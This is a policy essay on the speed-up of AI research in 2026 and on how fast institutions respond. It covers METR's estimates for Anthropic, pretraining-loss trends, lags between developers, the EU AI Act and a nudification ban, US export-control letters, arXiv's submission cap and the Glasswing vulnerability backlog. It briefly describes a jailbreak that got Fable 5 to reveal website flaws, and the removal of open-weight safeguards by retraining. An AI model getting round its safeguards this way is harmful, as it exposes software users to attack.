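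The main measure of progress was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

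The result depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

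METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ training operations.

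METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace. The 80% figure is the least certain of METR's main estimates, because nobody can observe the same company doing the same research without AI.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats this as very weak evidence, since people answered casually and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a July analysis, METR (2026) considered researchers who were producing eight times as much code. If code is a poor substitute for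 the rest of their work, they might be writing code at least 23 times as fast but getting only 2.75 times as much research done.

Overall progress speeds up even less than research labour does. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms are only part of progress. To double a company's pace of progress, AI has to help its researchers enormously, or something else has to improve at the same time.

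Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that explaining the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might show others how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR admits that it could lose access later if it criticises a company's redactions. On the other hand, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed.

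Outsiders also learned of the change late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. It published that opinion in November, almost four months after the July date.

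### One acceleration or two?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up but doubts that AI assistance was the reason. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's rate didn't double until late 2025, and that might be the same improvement arriving a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't.

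Other data partly fit this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow models only five attempts and no outside tools. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together would also be expected if Anthropic had partly been catching up.

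In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), another commenter redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The data fit that version quite well too. The explanation matters for institutions because AI-assisted research might lead to further improvements, since each better model helps to build the next, while a one-time jump or a late improvement need not. One year of scores cannot separate these explanations, but a few more models should help.

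### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, partly to support a proposal for common limits on frontier development. The paper compares models by their pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when it learns to predict the next word or fragment in a huge body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next fragment rose from 37% to 47% across the three models.

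In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

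However, AI was not improving seven times as fast overall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. Most of the improvement in those years came from later stages of training, which loss does not measure, so the old line makes earlier progress look too slow. There is also a bias in the other direction, because no model can predict code perfectly, and as loss approaches its unknown minimum, a small fall may bring a large gain in ability.

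OpenAI credits the steep fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though AI has contributed meaningful design ideas to its newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a plausible history in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already had, all within about six months. A company can gain from such a backlog only once. The loss record is therefore good evidence that pretraining sped up, but weak evidence that AI caused it.

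### Google DeepMind's report of no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reached a calmer conclusion in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new flagship model, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of code changes. Engineers handed 11.9% of changes over completely to an AI agent in September, up from 7.5% in April.

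The laboratory's index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. The later rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, which is the lower of the figures that would not have surprised METR at Anthropic. Six months of data is too little to distinguish a 30% speed-up from none, so the two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

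Google's leaders have since sounded less calm than the report. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the same month that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. In an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called this a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Neither gave a measurement. The newest models may have changed the situation since September, or the leaders may be counting any help from AI as self-improvement.

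Another weakness of the indices is that they mostly contain tasks with answers that a computer can check. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on such tests with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts had implied. Real work is messier than a test, which gives some support to the view that diffusion will be slow. That support is weaker for AI research, where many results, such as whether a change lowers a model's loss, are easy to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that public models' abilities in this area are becoming harder to measure.

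### When AI does all the research

At all three companies, people still direct the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen after people stopped directing it. Much of their answer depends on a parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips.

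Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy ideas go first, so the next doubling takes more effort. If *r* is 1, it takes exactly twice as much effort, and twice as many researchers need the same time as before. If *r* is above 1, the effort less than doubles and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, the effort more than doubles and progress slows down. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, the results are:

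| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 13 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

An *r* of 1 is the threshold between steady and accelerating growth. Even at that threshold, software improves a thousandfold within one parliamentary term, so steady growth can still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

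The estimates of *r* are poor. The best early data came from computer vision, where Epoch AI's researchers found a value of about 1.4. Davidson later adjusted this for language models and for the approach of physical limits, and gave a central guess of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that it is above 1.

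In the past, the number of researchers and the computing power for their experiments grew together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to progress, and more data of the same kind may not help much. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, data or computing power would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a surge of new pretraining ideas is conceivable as soon as 2027 because mathematics has just had a similar surge, but notes that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

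### How far behind the followers are

The leading companies have been close enough to overtake one another. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI took the lead by accelerating in 2024, and Anthropic later accelerated and overtook it. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped several rankings, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. Larsen argues that a small lead compounds once AI does the research, which would make such changes of leader less frequent. The changes are evidence that leads have not compounded so far, but AI has not yet taken over the research.

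Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

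Such figures depend on the choice of tests. Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October that firm had revised its main index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny, although the models had not changed. A trailing developer that trains towards well-known tests can look closer to the leader than it is, and the larger gap in cybersecurity may be a better guide to the gap in difficult, dangerous work.

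Published estimates of the lag between developers also leave out models that companies have not released. When METR reported in November, Anthropic had three unreleased models, and it had finished training the oldest, Model 2, in July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether AI could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the released Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built Model 2 mainly for internal work, or judged it too dangerous to release.

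Release dates can misstate the lag between developers because some hold finished models back longer than others. Suppose a leader releases a model four months after finishing it, and a follower releases an equally good one three months later, having finished it only a month before. The public lag is three months, but the real lag is six. If both held their models back for the same length of time, the two lags would be equal. Chinese developers publish little about their internal models, so outsiders cannot confidently correct for this difference.

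### Few suppliers behind many developers

AI developers can be evenly matched and still depend on the same few companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia and Google. Amazon, Microsoft and Google earned just over 60% of the world's cloud-computing revenue in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. All three build their own AI models and own parts of their rivals. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

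As long as suppliers sell to everyone, a laboratory that falls behind can buy the same chips as the leader, which keeps developers close together. A shortage could change that if cloud companies put their own laboratories first. For example, a cloud company with 100 chips might give 40 to its own laboratory and 30 to each of two outside customers. If its supply fell to 70, it could keep 40 for its laboratory and cut each customer to 15. The customers would then lose half their chips in a 30% shortage, even though no one had overtaken them in research.

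Capital also limits the number of developers. Kaplan's figures suggest that the final training run of a leading model is not the main obstacle, but Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and serving customers. Anthropic was preparing a share sale that ETV Bharat said might be the largest in history. A newcomer would have to raise comparable sums before it had comparable revenue. The number of developers could therefore fall if investors lost patience, even if the technology kept spreading.

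One advantage of this concentration is that a government can more easily supervise a handful of chip makers and cloud companies than hundreds of firms that adapt models. But the same few points of control would be just as useful to anyone who wanted to shut rivals out, including a government.

### The adaptation buffer

A short lag also shortens the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, uses the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks governments cannot keep a capability scarce for long, because others learn to reproduce it with ever less computing power. She argues that governments should treat the first demonstration as a warning and use the buffer to strengthen defences, for example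 by having companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

The cost of using AI partly determines how long institutions have to adapt. Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 in AI use today would cost $100 in about 22 months, and a $100,000 task would reach $100 in about 32 months. Some costs fall much faster. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a fall of more than 80-fold a year.

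To misuse a capability, someone needs enough money to run the model and a way around its safeguards. Users can get around an open-weight model's safeguards by retraining it. A lone fraudster with $100 may still be unable to afford the capability for a year or two after an open model has caught up. A criminal group that can spend $10,000 on an attack only has to wait for the open model, which gives defenders six or seven months in cybersecurity, by Epoch AI's estimate.

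Faster progress can leave defenders less time for each dangerous capability even if every buffer stays the same length. If a new capability appears once a year and each buffer lasts six months, defenders have half of every year free. If one appears every three months, they are always preparing for two at once, usually with the same staff.

### Why the same lag means more when progress is faster

Anthropic's index shows how a fixed lag turns into a larger gap in ability. In dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the score has recently risen by about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of 15.3. The table treats these as the speed of the frontier and applies the measured lags, using 6.5 months for cybersecurity:

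| Speed of the frontier | Gap with a 3-month lag | Gap with a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 15.3 points a year (before October 2025) | 3.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 29 points a year (since then) | 7.3 points | 15.7 points |
| 58 points a year (if the speed doubled again) | 14.5 points | 31.4 points |

A developer that has stayed three months behind the leader is now as far behind in ability as one six months behind used to be. To keep the old gap, it would have to halve its lag. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, a three-month lag equals only about four months of progress at the earlier pace.

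The gap could become much larger if AI took over the research and *r* were above 1. For example, two developers could follow the path in the earlier table, with the second always three months behind and learning nothing from the first. When the leader has completed ten doublings, its software would be 4% more efficient than the follower's if *r* is 0.7, twice as efficient if *r* is 1, six times as efficient if *r* is 1.2, and more than a hundred times as efficient if *r* is 2. Leaks and published research would narrow these gaps, as Kokotajlo's correction of his own essay implies, but Anthropic's redactions show that a company can withhold its most important ideas.

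The same arithmetic can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's loss test and scored 0.819, about 0.06 behind the model that did the mathematics. OpenAI would have needed 32 months to close that gap at its old pace, but under five at its new one. Microsoft can therefore be only a few months behind while missing progress that used to take years. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, only the lag in months matters, but wherever relative ability decides a contest, the missing progress matters.

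### The first two premises at the end of 2026

Progress has so far been gradual, as the first premise requires. The available scores have risen faster over time, with perhaps one jump, at Mythos, but people have used each generation of models before the next arrived. If METR is right, though, a legislature that takes two years to respond to Anthropic's models now faces as much progress as four years used to bring. The premise is least certain for the near future. According to the iXBT article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the consultancy Gladstone AI in October that they expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. They know the internal data, but they also have reasons to overestimate their own field.

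The premise that many developers will stay competitive is better supported than the premise that progress will be gradual. At least three companies have led or shared the lead within about two years, and open models have followed within months. The small number of suppliers and the internal models that outsiders cannot see both weaken this premise. It also depends on gradual progress more than gradualists usually acknowledge, because if progress is fast enough, a three-month lag is no longer small.

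## New rules for AI use since 2023

By the end of 2026, enough AI rules had taken effect to compare how fast different institutions respond. Response times ranged from a few days to more than seven years, but they depend on the starting point they are measured from. The fairest seems to be when the public or the institution clearly knew of a problem, although this makes institutions that were slow to notice look faster than they were.

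### Seven years for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" AI, meaning systems used for purposes such as hiring, education, policing, border control and running critical infrastructure. Companies that sell these systems must, for example, assess the risks, keep records and make sure a person can overrule the system. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, and the final text also put duties on developers of general-purpose models.

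The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply at different times, as the law firm CMS (2026) explains. Bans on a few practices began in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems should have started on 2 August 2026, but by then the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties.

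An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties would have begun, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026). Uses on the Act's high-risk list now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys, has until 2 August 2028. Those deadlines fall 79 and 87 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

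The case for delaying the duties was reasonable. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, said in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* that the aim was legal certainty. If the duties had begun on time, companies would have risked fines for failing to meet unfinished standards. But someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in 2026 can rely only on older laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, which the Commission decided five years earlier were not enough.

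The parts of the Act that already apply have had mixed results. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities started enforcing it only in August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models have to report serious incidents. But according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks this may be partly because it is unclear which incidents developers have to report.

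### A ban in eleven months

The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, the EU's fastest AI rule. At the start of 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, to undress real people in fake images. The Commission said it was looking seriously into complaints, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Members of the European Parliament proposed the ban in March and reached a deal with the member states on 7 May. The ban took effect on 2 December.

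Lawmakers could move this fast partly because the AI Act already had a list of forbidden practices, a scale of fines and authorities to impose them. Lawmakers only had to add an item to the list, and they could do so in a bill to amend the Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal. Most companies had little to lose from the ban, and the same bill gave many of them up to 16 more months to comply with the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

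The reaction to the scandal took eleven months, but the problem was older than the scandal. China had already passed rules on fake images of real people in 2022.

It is too early to tell whether the EU's ban on nudify apps and non-consensual AI-generated nudes works. On its first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps and images from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports doubts about whether many national authorities have the legal powers to enforce it.

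### Washington in June 2026

The United States had no comparable law when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them without human help. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on reviewing such models at a ceremony on 21 May, but the White House called it off. Trump said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

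Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. It invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the draft (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). It also rules out compulsory licensing. National security officials had until 1 August to decide which models to cover and how to test them (Spencer Fane, *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, 2026). The government has kept the scheme secret, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner called it a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

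The administration went much further on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own employees, from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The letter relied on export controls, which usually restrict the sale abroad of goods with military uses. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

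The apparent trigger was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and researchers at Amazon had got it to reveal security flaws when they pointed it at websites. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the risk no different from that of other models already on the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

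On 26 June a second letter let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The shutdown had lasted 19 days.

The letter stopped people using the models almost at once, but it is doubtful that it made anyone safer. The extra safeguards may have been an improvement, but Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) points out that the letter also cut off security specialists in allied countries who were using the models for defence. Nor did it apply to foreign developers. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. A model that is good at coding is not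 necessarily good at breaking into computers, but once the weights are public, anyone can download them and a letter to an American company cannot withdraw them.

### A limit on scientific papers

Institutions outside government have had to adapt too. Volunteer moderators check submissions to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review). Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

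arXiv tried several narrower measures first. In 2024 it stopped authors from having more than three papers under review at once. It later began requiring outside peer review for surveys and opinion papers in computer science. In May 2026 it announced one-year suspensions for authors whose papers contained clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit no more than two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators spend time on them too, and a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it (The Insider, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

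Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September. The rule on joint papers may be one reason. If 1,000 people had each been uploading five papers a month, the limit would cut the total by 3,000, or about 7%. But if their co-authors uploaded the three papers over each person's limit, the total would stay the same.

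One month is weak evidence that the limit failed, because October may be busier than September and submissions might have risen further without the limit. The total also doesn't show whether moderators spent less time on poor papers, which was the limit's main purpose. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

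Software developers got advance warning that most institutions do not get. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it kept the model off the market and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to companies and open-source groups that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to let them repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Fable 5 became available to the public in June, so defenders had a head start of about two months.

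Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, has been harder to repair. Its maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic publishes a running count of what it has reported to them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

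| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Even after a patch is released, some users may not have installed it.

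The security company VulnCheck gives a bleaker account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic's models produced 11,813 new findings. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the gap between the two counts of fixes. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", but its total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure covers what partners such as Microsoft repair in their own products.

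Some of the reported flaws in the backlog are not real. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, confirming 94%. Human checking was so slow that Anthropic began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them. The maintainer of curl, a very widely used data transfer tool, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

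So far the backlog has caused little visible damage. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers exploited two of them. That could change as attackers get better tools, since another model could find the unrepaired flaws.

### Response times compared

| Response | Problem plain by | Adopted | In effect | Time taken | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties (listed uses) | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months | None yet |
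| arXiv's limit | 2024 | October 2026 | October 2026 | About 2 years | Submissions rose 4% in a month |
| EU nudification ban | January 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months | First questions to companies |
| US early-access order | April 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 | 4 months | Secret |
| US export controls on Anthropic | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Days | Models offline for 19 days |
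| Early access for defenders | April 2026 | April 2026 | April 2026 | None | Many repairs, but a growing backlog |

Frontier capabilities stay exclusive for only a few months, or six to seven in cybersecurity. Only the last three responses in the table fit within this adaptation buffer. The EU's high-risk duties will have taken twelve times as long as the cybersecurity buffer.

Adopting a measure in time may also not be enough. If an open-weight model needed six or seven months to match Mythos Preview, it would have appeared in October or early November. Defenders had started work on the very first day, yet by 2 November open-source maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. (Many of those reports were recent, which makes the share look worse than it is.)

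A rule meant to stop criminals from getting a dangerous capability is much less useful once they can download it. Rules against some other harms are still worth having late, though people go unprotected in the meantime. Anyone could already make fake nudes when the EU acted, but a ban can still help by forcing app stores to remove the apps and exposing companies that sell them to fines. The EU's high-risk duties apply to uses such as screening job applicants, so a better model doesn't make them obsolete.

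Responses came quickly where there was little to define and few people to persuade. Almost nobody defends nudification apps, and the law to ban them already existed. Lutnick could send a letter under powers his department already had, or believed it had. Anthropic could decide alone who got Mythos first. The high-risk duties, by contrast, covered many uses and depended on 27 member states, new authorities and the committees that write technical standards.

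arXiv has a single decision-maker but did not act quickly, because its problem was hard to define. It allows authors to use AI, and the same tools can help produce a good paper or a padded one. The limit avoids this difficulty because it applies to the number of papers, not their quality. Software flaws are a clear enough problem, but 680 projects each decide what to repair, and nobody can order a volunteer to write a patch. Mozilla could act faster because it controls its own browser.

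Who benefits from a change probably also affects how quickly it passes, as it did with limited liability in the 1850s. The EU took just over eight months to propose and pass the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, because companies wanted the extra time and the approaching deadline forced a decision. The same legislature can therefore act quickly or slowly. It is hard to say which of these advantages mattered most, since there are only six cases and several of the advantages often occurred together.

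### Are fast rules arbitrary and slow ones useless?

Critics of the June letter objected to both the decision and how the government made it. The letter never appeared in the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules, so other developers could not tell what might get their own models withdrawn. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the permission requirement that Trump's order had ruled out ten days earlier. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* complains that a few people acted in private on reports nobody else could read.

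The legal basis was weak too. Lawfare says this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. A Biden-era rule would have added the weights of advanced models to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025, as Harvard Law Review points out. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because the government published no reasons for the letter, outsiders could not rule out that it was partly a punishment.

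In the government's defence, a public rule-making process would have taken months, and that delay would have mattered if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared. The administration also corrected itself quickly, whereas a bad statute might have stayed in force for years. But a 19-day shutdown only gives the government time to respond, and it has not said how it used that time.

The letter looked arbitrary for reasons beyond its speed. Of the quick rules, only the American ones were secret, and only the letter singled out one company. arXiv's limit took effect on the day it was announced, but arXiv gave reasons and figures, applied the limit to every author, and was open about it being temporary. The nudification ban went through Parliament and the member states in the ordinary way. Heath (2026) had already warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order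 relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rule-making.

Slow rules can still be useful. The EU had a list of banned practices to add to in 2026 only because it had spent three years negotiating the AI Act. Slow laws can create powers that officials later use quickly, much as Britain's weak Act of 1802 helped later factory reformers. But they often come too late to address the first few years of harm, which may be the only years that matter if the harm is irreversible.

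A legislature could set the conditions for emergency action in advance. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but wants them to publish what triggers a review. Export rules for encryption did this for decades by stating the key length above which controls applied, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. On 4 June, two US representatives from opposing parties released a 269-page draft bill that would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems.

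Choosing the trigger is harder for AI than it was for encryption. A threshold based on computing power goes out of date as better algorithms achieve the same abilities with less computing. De Mooy suggests also using abilities, such as automated hacking, as triggers. These triggers should go out of date more slowly, but someone has to test for the abilities before each release, and a developer that disagrees with the result needs somewhere to appeal.

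## Changes in property, contract and liability law

Much of the law that applies to AI predates it, and judges have been adapting that law one lawsuit at a time. This requires someone willing to sue but not a legislative majority. Judges have done most of this adaptation in copyright law, because developers needed huge amounts of text that other people had written.

### The material AI learns from

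In the United States, whether a developer needs permission to train on copyrighted work depends mostly on fair use, a defence that excuses some copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying for a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to qualify as fair use.

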